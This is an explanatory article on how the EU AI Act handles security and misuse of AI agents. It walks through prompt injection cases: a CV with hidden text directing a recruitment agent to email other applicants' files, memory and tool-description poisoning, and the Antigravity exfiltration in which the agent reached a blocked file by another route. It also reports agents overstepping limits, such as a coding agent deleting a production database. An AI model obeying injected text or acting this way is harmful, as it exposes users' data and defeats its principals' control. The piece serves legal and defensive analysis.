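# Security and misuse safeguards for AI agents under the EU AI Act

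## AI agents and the structure of the AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers any company that places AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that lawmakers finished the Act before AI agents came into wide use.

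An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools that read from or change the outside world. A chatbot can explain how to file an expense claim, while an agent with the right access can file it. That access creates two security problems. Outsiders can trick an agent into working for them, and the people who control an agent can use it to cause harm. The AI Act deals with both through rules for AI in general, so much of the difficulty is working out which rules apply to which company, and from what date.

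### What an agent consists of

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an e-mail or move money by itself. Ordinary software around it supplies standing instructions (what the agent is for and what it must not do), a list of tools with a description of each, and often a memory, which consists of notes that the software stores and gives back to the model at later steps or in later sessions.

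The agent then works in a loop. One common type described in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) handles a company's invoices. When an employee asks such an agent to deal with the week's bills, the software passes the request to the model together with the instructions and the tool list. The model responds with a line of structured text that names a tool, such as the one that opens the mailbox. The software runs that tool and adds the result to the model's input. Once the input includes the invoices, the model calls further tools to extract the amounts, compare them with the purchase orders and trigger the payment. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, or when a person or a preset limit stops it.

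Nannini and colleagues list five traits that distinguish agents: they plan, use external tools, take intermediate steps without human approval for each one, change things outside themselves, and adjust to the results. They regard tool use as the decisive difference between an agent and a language model on its own. Agents range from those that ask for human approval before every action to those that never ask.

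It is unclear exactly which systems count as agents. A program that only searches the web and writes summaries changes nothing outside itself, so on a strict reading of the five traits it is not an agent, but Nannini and colleagues include similar research agents in their own list. The wider definition is better for security because an attacker only needs the system to read text from outside.

### Hijacking and deliberate misuse

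The invoice agent reads material that strangers wrote, and it acts with its owner's permissions. An attacker can exploit this by sending an invoice that contains an instruction telling the agent to pay into a different account. This technique is called indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page or e-mail, to make it act for the attacker. When it works, the agent is hijacked and uses its owner's permissions to do the attacker's work, without the attacker needing a password.

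Outsiders can sometimes turn an agent against its owner's interests through ordinary conversation. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees persuaded it to give steep discounts. In a later trial at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the agent lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The sums were small, but the customers had no authority over the agent.

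Deliberate misuse is harmful use of an agent by the person who controls it. For example, someone might tell a coding agent to find a way into a hospital's network, or have an e-mail agent write to thousands of pensioners in the name of their bank. In such cases the agent is following its controller's orders, not malfunctioning.

Who can be expected to prevent harm depends on whether an agent has been hijacked or is being deliberately misused by whoever controls it. Everyone with a legitimate role in the agent has an interest in stopping a hijacker, and the organisation using it can help by limiting its permissions or requiring confirmation before payments. These measures do not stop deliberate misuse, because the attacker controls the settings, so the companies that built the agent or the model have to provide safeguards that the attacker cannot change.

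EU law makes roughly the same division. The requirements for high-risk systems address, among other things, "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties", in the words of a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the head of an EU law) in the amending act of July 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself pays relatively little attention to malicious users, and that the detailed demands concerning misuse are in the Code of Practice, the voluntary code of July 2025 through which providers of general-purpose models can show compliance. The two areas overlap, since model providers can train their models to resist injected instructions, and the company that sells an agent can watch for abusive customers.

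Some incidents fit neither description. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) attributes the attack to a "rogue agent". The Code of Practice treats this kind of loss of control as a separate risk.

### An AI system with a general-purpose model inside

The Act does not define agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on the European Commission's help site for the Act, explains why the Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose AI model, which Article 3(63) defines as a model that can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. It also usually has an interface, which recital 97 lists among the components that turn a model into a system. An agent is therefore usually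 an AI system under Article 3(1) that runs on a general-purpose model, so the rules for AI systems and the rules for general-purpose models are both relevant. The Commission says only "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of things.

The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) is broad enough to cover AI agents. Such a system operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent satisfies every element of this definition. The autonomy element covers agents whether or not they ask permission, and the element about influence covers tool use. The definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions only as examples of outputs, so it can also cover a payment order, which is not obviously any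 of these but certainly affects its environment.

Nannini and colleagues treat an agent as a system and the model inside it as a separate regulatory object, each with its own provider who has its own duties. This fits the layout of the Act better than the Commission's wording does, since Chapter V addresses providers of models and Chapter III addresses, among others, providers and deployers of high-risk systems. The Commission writes that the rules for systems and the rules for models also apply to agents, which might suggest that whoever sells an agent must satisfy both.

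The Act has mentioned agents since July 2026, when it was amended by what lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Annex XIV, a list of codes that the bodies assessing high-risk systems before sale use to state which kinds of AI they are competent to examine. Code AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The entry contains no definitions and gives agent providers no new duties. It also fits poorly with code AIH 0301, which already covers systems based on general-purpose models, including most agents.

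The Commission calls its considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage", a phrase Nannini and colleagues quoted in April 2026. It has since added the Omnibus's new dates to the same entry but kept the phrase. The Commission adds that the AI Office, its body that supervises general-purpose models, is watching developments and has invited tenders for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. More formal advice may take some time. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, members of the Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November and discussed agents as one possible subject for future work.

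The Commission has drafted a definition elsewhere, in its proposal of 11 November 2026 for a consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. The proposal defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and decisions with legal effects for its user without human intervention, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). It concerns purchases and contracts and does not change the AI Act's definitions.

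### Three roles

Suppose a software firm builds an agent that screens CVs, ranks the applicants and books interviews. It licenses the underlying model from an AI laboratory and sells the agent to a supermarket chain. The laboratory is the model provider, the company that places the model on the market. The software firm is the agent provider, because it places the finished agent on the market as an AI system. The supermarket chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority. (A professional working alone can be a deployer too. Someone who uses an agent purely for private purposes is not one, under Article 3(4).)

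One company can hold several of these roles, and this affects who supervises it. A laboratory that sells a coding agent built on its own model is both model provider and agent provider. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office exclusive competence over systems whose provider also makes the general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. National authorities supervise the CV agent in the example because the software firm and the laboratory are unrelated.

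The roles do not neatly match what each company knows. The laboratory understands the model best but cannot foresee which tools the software firm will connect to it. The software firm and the supermarket chain know the setting but depend on the laboratory to tell them the model's weaknesses. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen these gaps in knowledge, because some risks appear only once a model is running with particular tools in a particular setting.

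### High-risk systems and models with systemic risk

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by the legislation in Annex I (medical devices, toys and lifts, for example), or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for use in one of the eight sensitive areas in Annex III, which include education, employment and the administration of justice. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example, so the supermarket's recruitment agent is clearly high-risk.

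The Omnibus slightly narrowed the product route. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and a recital excludes systems that merely assist users, add convenience or automate tasks. An agent that schedules lift maintenance would therefore fall outside this route, unless its failure could endanger people.

Architecture plays no part in this. The agents that Nannini and colleagues map mostly share the same design, a language model that calls tools, and still land in different places:

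- The recruitment agent is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III.
- A customer-service agent has to meet transparency duties, and becomes high-risk if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions.
- A coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software does not appear as high-risk at all.

The Act categorises AI systems by the sensitivity of their use, which is a poor proxy for what an attacker could do with an agent's permissions. Article 15, the Act's cybersecurity requirement for AI systems, applies to a CV screener but not to a coding agent with access to a company's servers, although a hijacked coding agent could plausibly do far more damage. Agents sold for no particular purpose are even harder to classify.

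General-purpose models capable enough to be classified as having systemic risk fall under the additional duties of Article 55. A model is classified this way if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission notes that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive for designation under point (e) of Annex XIII.

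The two categories apply independently. If the recruitment agent runs on a model with systemic risk, the software firm falls under the high-risk rules and the laboratory under Article 55. If a coding agent runs on that model instead, only the laboratory has heavy obligations. Only the software firm has them if the recruitment agent runs on a smaller general-purpose model. Gardhouse and colleagues confine most of their analysis to the case where both categories apply, so the weaknesses they find exist even where the Act is strictest.

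### The timetable as of December 2026

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the high-risk rules were due to apply to the uses in Annex III.

| Rules | Date in the 2024 text | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of model providers (Chapter V) | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Compliance of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
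| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Model providers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for the first year. The amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, still contains the exception that delayed the fines. The Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness's *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now also demand access to the most capable models, and Uuk notes that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

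The Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, but they still set fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the rules will apply from those dates whether or not the standards are ready, and advises companies not to count on another extension. Until 2 December 2027, the provider of a recruitment agent has no duty under Article 15 to protect it against hijacking, though other EU laws may require something similar.

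Some agents will remain outside the high-risk rules for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Significant changes may be harder to identify in agents than in lifts or medical devices, because agent providers may replace the underlying model several times a year. The recital on this rule refers to whether the system's "type and model" stays the same, but gives no test for whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

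One new duty on misuse took effect early, on 2 December 2026, when the Act banned AI systems that produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a company at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban can apply to providers who never intended such use, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and they lack reasonable safeguards. The recitals list refusal training, prompt filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. The ban covers AI systems in every risk class, including agents, but only for these two kinds of material.

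The high-risk dates had not moved again by 3 December, when William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) repeated both of them. Much of what lawyers and researchers wrote before mid-2026 gives the old start date for the high-risk rules, 2 August 2026, and some of it describes the Omnibus as a proposal. Nannini and colleagues, for instance, worked from the draft of November 2025. According to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, most guidance still describes the text as it stood before 27 July. The duties of model providers kept their dates, so the Omnibus did not postpone the whole Act.

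## How outside text can redirect an agent

At each step of an agent's loop, the language model receives its instructions, the user's request, the tool list and all earlier tool results as one sequence of text. Nothing reliably ties each sentence to its author, so a sentence in a stranger's e-mail can have the same effect as one from the agent's owner.

Developers put markers around outside material, add a warning that the model should treat it as data, and train models to give it less weight. But the markers and the warning are also just input, and training gives the model only a tendency to respect them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that programming languages, type systems and access controls regulate how data moves through a traditional program, while in an agent any input can flow into any output. For example, if someone types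 an order to double their salary into the name field of a form, a properly written payroll program will store that text as a name.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes the most exposed design, in which CV-screening software appends the applicant's text directly to the employer's instructions. According to Barach, an injection succeeds only if some of the applicant's text ends up in the region reserved for instructions, so the paper proposes putting a marked fence around the CV. The fence stopped every attack in Barach's tests, but those tests replaced the language model with a simple program written to obey only text outside the fence. A real model also processes the text inside the fence and may follow it.

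*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker does not need access to the conversation between the user and the agent. A record in a database that the agent consults can be enough to redirect the agent.

An injected instruction differs from an adversarial example, a kind of attack that researchers knew about before agents existed. In an adversarial example, an attacker alters an image so slightly that a person may not notice, but a classifier that used to label it correctly now gets it wrong. The alteration has no meaning in itself. It exploits numerical details of the model, and its direct result is one wrong answer from a fixed list. An injected instruction usually works because of what it means, so an attacker can write it in plain English without having studied the model. It can lead to any series of actions that the agent's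 tools allow.

Prompt injections and adversarial examples overlap. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish handwritten injections from optimised ones in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. A handwritten injection might falsely state that the original task is finished and introduce a new one. For an optimised injection, an algorithm adjusts a string of characters until a particular model's output is as close as possible to what the attacker wants. The string often looks like nonsense to people, much as the altered pixels of an adversarial image do. The distinction matters legally. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act lists adversarial examples, but not prompt injection, among the attacks that providers of high-risk systems must guard against.

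### A CV with hidden instructions

Suppose the supermarket chain's recruitment agent can read CVs, open all applicants' files and send e-mail. Recruitment is an awkward setting for such an agent because, as Barach observes, applicants supply the material used to assess them.

One applicant for a store manager job adds a paragraph to a CV in white text on a white background. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV, but the agent's software extracts all the text in the file, including the white paragraph.

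An employee then asks the agent to draw up a shortlist. As the agent opens each CV, the software adds the text to the model's input, including the text of the one with the hidden paragraph. The applicant has phrased this paragraph as a rule of the hiring process, requiring the other applicants' files to be sent to an outside address for checking before anyone is ranked.

If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it next calls the tool that opens files. The software runs the tool and returns the files, which contain home addresses, dates of birth and references. The model then calls the e-mail tool to send the contents of the files to the outside address. The mail server accepts the message because it comes from a valid company account. Afterwards the agent returns to the CVs and completes the shortlist.

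The employee receives a plausible shortlist and may never learn about the e-mail. Each tool works as its makers intended, and the company's logs contain only actions the agent had permission to take. The theft is possible because the same agent can read a stranger's text, open private files and send messages.

An applicant would need some luck for this to work. Job seekers may know that employers use automated screening, but they rarely know which product is used or which tools it has. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public hacking competition with 41 scenarios, qualifies its own results by noting that real attackers would first have to find out details such as the names of the available tools. However, a vaguely worded instruction may be enough, since the model selects the tool that fits, and an attacker can apply for many jobs.

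Real applicants do hide text in their CVs, though rarely to give the software instructions. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. Applicants had, for example, matched the colour of the text to the background or shrunk it to an unreadable size. More than 90% of the injected passages contained no instructions, only material such as lists of skills that the applicant wanted the software to count. Explicit instructions therefore appeared in roughly one CV in a thousand, or fewer.

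The share of CVs with hidden injections spiked in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number kept growing because applicants submitted more CVs. These figures count all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Part of the collection spans six and a half years, so some of the hidden skill lists were probably aimed at simple keyword filters rather than language models.

### Other routes to the model

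Any text that reaches the model can carry an instruction. Web pages are the most open route because anyone can publish one. If the recruitment agent follows a link from a CV to the applicant's portfolio site, the applicant can change that page after the CV has passed every check. Agents that can run code are at particular risk. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, cites work by the security firm Positive Security on Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent. Auto-GPT opened a web page controlled by an attacker and ran a script recommended there, which broke out of its isolated environment.

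An agent with a memory can remain compromised long after it has read the malicious text. The hidden paragraph in the CV might contain an instruction to save a note that applicants from a certain agency have already passed their background checks. The note would then affect later sessions, when nobody is looking at the original CV. Sotiropoulos describes such an attack on Google's Gemini, in which an attacker's text entered the long-term memory and distorted answers weeks later. Such errors are hard to trace because the cause and the effect lie in different conversations.

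Tool descriptions can also redirect an agent, since the supplier of a tool usually writes its description. A dishonest supplier of a calendar tool could state in the description that every booking requires the applicant's complete file. The recruitment agent might then hand over the file of every applicant it invites, even if no applicant has tampered with a CV. A tool's output can mislead the model in the same way. Kim and colleagues add that attackers can put malicious code into the tool itself, which does not require influencing the model.

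Instructions can also spread from one agent to another. Suppose the recruitment agent sends a summary of each successful applicant to a second agent that drafts employment contracts. An injected instruction may remain in the summary, and the second agent then receives it from inside the company. Authority can spread too. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant with extensive rights on GitHub, a platform for storing code, accidentally passes its access token to a weaker agent that coordinates tasks. An attacker who can reach only the weaker agent then uses that agent to make a private code repository public. Security specialists call a program like the weaker agent a confused deputy, because it uses its authority for someone who has none.

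Some attacks use only actions the agent is permitted to take. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, an e-mail agent summarises an inbox that contains a fake marketing message with instructions to mark an e-mail about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An e-mail agent normally has permission to mark messages as read, and every summary leaves something out. A similar attack could make the recruitment agent move a rival's application to the rejected pile. A ban on sending files outside the company would not prevent this, because no file leaves the company.

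Attackers can also feed the agent false facts instead of instructions. Kim and colleagues treat this as a separate technique, malicious data injection, and give the example of an attacker who supplies the value of a sensitive financial parameter. The hidden skill lists in CVs fit this description well, although Zhang and colleagues count them as prompt injection. The distinction matters for defence because software that searches for suspicious commands will not find any in a list of invented qualifications.

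Human review does not necessarily catch the problem. Sotiropoulos describes an agent that declares a fraudulent supplier payment safe because of a false entry in its memory. A finance employee reviews the payment and approves it, relying on information that the attacker had already corrupted.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

The best-documented data theft of this kind is a November 2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's code editor with built-in agents. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a developer wants to connect an application to an Oracle product and gives Antigravity the address of an online guide. Halfway down, the guide contains instructions in one-point type. Willison (2025) quotes part of this text in a blog entry also titled *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*. The quoted part advertises a nonexistent tool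 for visualising the developer's code, with instructions to supply a summary and a few code snippets as input.

Gemini, the model behind the agent, gathered the snippets and then tried to open a file containing passwords and access keys. Antigravity's default settings prevented its file reader from opening this file, so Gemini printed the contents with a terminal command instead. It then built a web address that included the stolen data and started a second agent to open this address in a browser. Opening the address delivered the data because the attacker could read a log of all requests to the site.

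Two further safeguards failed because of how Google had configured them. Antigravity restricts its browser to a list of approved sites, but the default list included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests. PromptArmor had also accepted the recommended settings, which let the model decide when to ask a person for approval. The attack required the user to have switched on the browser tools, but PromptArmor says it found three other ways to extract data without them.

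Gardhouse and Oueslati call the Antigravity case a "real-world incident", which is misleading because PromptArmor staged it and reported no victims. PromptArmor did not notify Google privately before publishing, reasoning that Google already knew about the risk and warned users of it when they first opened the program. PromptArmor describes this warning but no fix.

Other researchers found similar weaknesses in the same product. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes flaws that Embrace The Red had reported in May 2025 to Windsurf, the company whose code Google licensed for Antigravity. The flaws were still present when Google released its own editor. In 0DIN's *Faking the Pipeline*, the attacker hides instructions in the title of a web page, disguised as an error log with a recovery procedure. The agent then leaks an access key that the researchers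 had planted. This result is less striking because the user in the test had told the agent to do what the page said.

In a newer case, Willison reported on 12 January 2026 that a single untrusted email could hijack Superhuman AI, an email assistant, when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. The assistant then submitted content from dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form. This worked because the app was allowed to load images from the Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form stores data contained in the address of such a request. Willison describes a vulnerability and names no victims, so this was probably a finding by researchers rather than an actual theft. Superhuman treated it as a high priority and issued a fix. Correcting the image rule would block this way of sending out stolen data, but it would not make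 the model less likely to follow hidden instructions.

The hidden text in CVs, by contrast, comes from real applicants. Zhang and colleagues mention another real case from 2025, in which academics used prompt injection to manipulate peer review of their papers. In both cases people wanted a better assessment of themselves or their work, a very different aim from stealing passwords.

It is harder to say how often criminals hijack agents to steal data. Kim and colleagues list access to private code repositories and personal bank accounts among recent incidents, but such lists can mix demonstrations with crimes, as the confusion over Antigravity shows. The lack of confirmed thefts offers little reassurance, because a hijacked agent may leave only records of permitted actions.

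### How OWASP and researchers classify the threat

OWASP, a non-profit community known for its rankings of software security risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed, and the expert review board included representatives of the European Commission and of NIST, the American standards institute. The list is non-binding guidance.

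Its first category, Agent Goal Hijack, covers the recruitment example most directly. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, defines it as steering an agent toward someone else's objectives. Kim and colleagues' survey of 128 papers sorts attacks mainly by how the attacker gets in. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Attack on the recruitment agent | Closest category in the OWASP list | Closest category in Kim and colleagues |
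|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a CV or on a linked page | Agent Goal Hijack | Indirect prompt injection |
| False note in the agent's memory | Memory & Context Poisoning | Memory poisoning |
| Demand for files in a calendar tool's description | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Tool poisoning and manipulation |
| Instruction passed to the contracts agent in a summary | Cascading Failures | No separate attack route |
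| Rival's application moved to the rejected pile | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Unauthorised action (a risk, not an attack route) |

The other OWASP categories are Identity and Privilege Abuse, Unexpected Code Execution, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation and Rogue Agents. Some names differ between versions. The sixth category is "Memory & Context Injection" in the part of Sotiropoulos's slides that still shows the release candidate, and "Memory & Context Poisoning" in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

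The list also includes risks other than hijacking. As an example of a rogue agent, Sotiropoulos cites a coding agent from the company Replit that, with no attacker involved, invented a maintenance task for itself and then deleted a production database.

Kim and colleagues group attackers by the access they have at the time of the attack. An external attacker can only change material that the agent might read, a user-level attacker can write to the agent directly, and an internal attacker controls some of its components. The applicant with the doctored CV is an external attacker, the type with the least access. The survey describes this type as highly realistic and internal attackers as less practical.

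The survey lists memory poisoning under internal attackers, which probably makes it look harder than it is. In the attack on Gemini's memory, the attacker only had to supply text that the assistant then stored.

The survey by Kim and colleagues uses EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, to show how one weakness leads to the next. Outsiders can send the user e-mail, so an attacker can deliver a malicious document that way. The assistant retrieves the document, its contents influence the output, and private data ends up on the attacker's server without the user clicking on anything. The theft from the recruitment agent follows the same sequence. A company could interrupt it at several points, for instance by preventing the agent from sending files to unknown addresses even if the model has already accepted the false instruction.

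OWASP's categories overlap because some describe how an attack gets in and others describe the damage it does. The theft of the applicants' files, for example, is a goal hijack that also involves misuse of the e-mail tool. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a catalogue of 284 attacks published in November, avoids some of this overlap by assigning each attack one primary cause and separately recording how it enters the system, what activates it, what it aims at and how long it persists.

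The OWASP list and the survey by Kim and colleagues came out too late to shape the first drafts of the European cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI. Nannini and colleagues found in April 2026 that the working documents did not yet reflect either.

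## What Article 15 requires of a high-risk agent

From 2 December 2027, the software firm that sells the recruitment agent will have to comply with Article 15 of the AI Act. The article requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a high-risk system's life. It does not mention prompt injection, so whether the firm must protect the agent against a doctored CV depends on what a few general phrases mean, and there is no case law on them yet.

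Most of them are in paragraph 5, which covers cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues cite this duty as Article 15(4), but paragraph 4 covers robustness in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Their number probably comes from an earlier draft, since *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes one in which robustness was paragraph 3.

### The applicant as an "unauthorised third party"

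Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand interference by "unauthorised third parties" with their "use, outputs or performance". An applicant works for neither the software firm nor the supermarket, so is clearly a third party. It is less clear whether the applicant is "unauthorised", because the supermarket invited people to send in CVs. A provider could argue that someone who uses the official application form is authorised, and that the paragraph covers only intruders who break into a server.

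If permission to submit something made a person authorised, paragraph 5 would often fail to cover adversarial examples, which it lists among the attacks to guard against. An attacker can submit one in the normal way, for instance by uploading an altered photograph to a system that accepts photographs. It makes more sense to ask what the applicant has permission to do. The supermarket lets applicants describe themselves, but it does not let them send other people's files to an outside address.

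Recital 76 is worded slightly differently, referring to "malicious third parties". Recitals are not strictly binding, but the EU's Court of Justice has given them great weight, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis of Article 15. The article itself does not require malice. If it did, the duty might not cover most people who hide text in their CVs, since they want an interview and mean no harm. The difference in wording matters little in practice, because a provider has to choose its safeguards before it knows who will apply or why.

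It is less clear whether the supplier of a deceptive calendar tool counts as "unauthorised". The supplier may have a contract with the software firm, which accepted the tool and its description. But accepting them did not give the supplier permission to collect applicants' files, so the supplier is probably unauthorised too.

The phrase "use, outputs or performance" covers both attacks on the recruitment agent. In the data theft, the applicant alters the agent's use by turning a screening tool into a way to copy files. The shortlist is still correct, so a test of the ranking alone would not reveal the attack. In the other attack, an injected instruction alters the output by moving a rival's application to the rejected pile.

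### Obedience as a "system vulnerability"

The duty covers attempts that exploit "system vulnerabilities", a term the AI Act does not define. A provider could object that developers train language models to follow instructions, so a model that follows one has no flaw to exploit.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a related EU law on the security of products with digital elements, supports the opposite reading. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent's tendency to follow strangers' instructions is a susceptibility even if no programmer made an error.

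The paragraph also refers to vulnerabilities of the system, which makes the legal question easier for agents. The recruitment agent's combined access to strangers' text, private files and outgoing e-mail is a weakness of the system, regardless of whether the model itself is vulnerable. Recital 76 also includes weaknesses in a system's other digital assets and in the underlying computer infrastructure. Nolte and colleagues do expect practical difficulties from the focus on systems, because they observe that the Act imposes its requirements on whole AI systems while machine learning research mostly concerns models.

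An applicant who hides a list of skills in her CV is plausibly a cyberattacker, because she exploits a vulnerability: the trick works only if the software extracts text that a person would not see. It would be odd to treat an applicant who openly but falsely claims to speak Portuguese as a cyberattacker, since she deceives the agent in the same way as she would deceive a recruiter.

### Injection and the list of attacks

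The last part of paragraph 5 lists attacks and requires the technical solutions to include measures against them "where appropriate". The names of these attacks come from machine learning research, and most describe attacks on a model or its training.

| Item in Article 15(5) | Usual meaning | Possible case in the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampering with training data | Someone plants false hiring records in the data that the firm uses to adjust its model |
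| Model poisoning | Tampering with pre-trained components used in training | The firm builds on a downloaded model that contains a hidden trigger |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | An applicant hides instructions in a CV, if obeying them counts as an error |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting secrets from a model, such as its training data | An attacker steals applicants' files, on an everyday reading of the term |
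| Model flaws | No settled meaning | The model follows instructions from anyone |

The entry in Article 15 most relevant to prompt injection covers "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Nolte and colleagues note that people can often hardly detect the changes in an adversarial example, and the same is true of white text in a CV.

The word "mistake" is hard to apply to the recruitment agent. An image classifier that labels a cat as a dog has clearly made a mistake. But when the agent sends the files away, the model has followed an instruction that was in its input, and this is a mistake only if one considers who was entitled to give instructions. The supermarket would certainly call it a mistake, and a court that gave the word its ordinary meaning would probably agree. The best argument against this reading is the technical terms in brackets after the phrase, which specialists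 use for a narrower class of attacks.

If obeying the wrong person counts as a mistake, the entry on inputs designed to cause a mistake covers more than doctored CVs. It can also cover a false note in the agent's memory, a deceptive tool description or a summary from another agent, because the software later gives each of these to the model as input. The false note is not data poisoning in the Act's sense, because it is not training data.

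It is similarly unclear whether "confidentiality attacks" covers the theft of applicants' files. Recital 76 gives the example of membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model, but the theft has nothing to do with training. The Commission's summary of Article 15, which is not legally binding, uses the broader expression "confidentiality breaches", which would include the theft.

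Gardhouse and colleagues consider the list "not well-suited to AI agents" because it focuses on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points. It leaves out hijacked systems that carry out a harmful plan over time, and harm that results from combining individually harmless actions.

This is a fair description of the list, but the missing examples concern what an agent does after an attack has succeeded, while the list mostly sorts attacks by how they enter the system. An attacker who wants the recruitment agent to steal files in forty small steps still has to get an instruction to the model first, so the number of steps does not take the attack outside the list.

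The duty also covers attacks that Article 15 does not name, so a provider could not defend itself by pointing out that the Act never mentions prompt injection. The measures must "include" those against the named attacks, which implies that there are others, and Recital 77 introduces data poisoning and adversarial attacks with the words "such as". The general resilience requirement is in a separate sentence that has no list. Gardhouse and colleagues partly accept this, calling Article 15 broad enough to address many forms of adversarial use and manipulation.

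The criticism is stronger as a prediction about how companies will behave. A firm short of time will probably work through the named attacks and stop there. *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning for EUAIA Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), which turns the Act into a checklist for language models, reduces this part of Article 15 to cybersecurity measures against "adversarial and poisoning attacks". A team that took this entry literally might test whether altered CVs can distort the ranking but never examine what the e-mail tool can do. The list draws attention to the model and away from the tools, where a hijacked agent does most of its damage, even though the firm's legal duty is not limited to the attacks listed.

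### Attacks by authorised users

A recruiter at the supermarket with a valid login might persuade the agent to open the files of applicants for management jobs at head office, which she has no right to see. She is an authorised user, and as an employee of the deployer she is hardly a third party, so Article 15(5), read literally, does not protect the applicants against her.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe robustness under Article 15 as the ability to keep working as intended when "users or third parties" try to get around the safeguards. This makes sense as engineering, but the article's cybersecurity paragraph mentions only third parties. The robustness paragraph does not obviously cover attacks by users either, because Nolte and colleagues read it as covering unintentional causes such as errors and faults. A deliberate attack by an insider is therefore difficult to place in either paragraph.

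One solution is to rely on paragraph 1, which requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity without specifying who the attacker must be. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect systems, their users and other people affected by cyber threats. Nolte and colleagues think this definition may also apply to the AI Act, because Article 42(2) treats high-risk systems certified under the Cybersecurity Act as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Under that definition, the applicants are among the "other people", so the firm would owe them some protection from a prying recruiter. It could, for example, give the agent only the access rights of whoever is using it.

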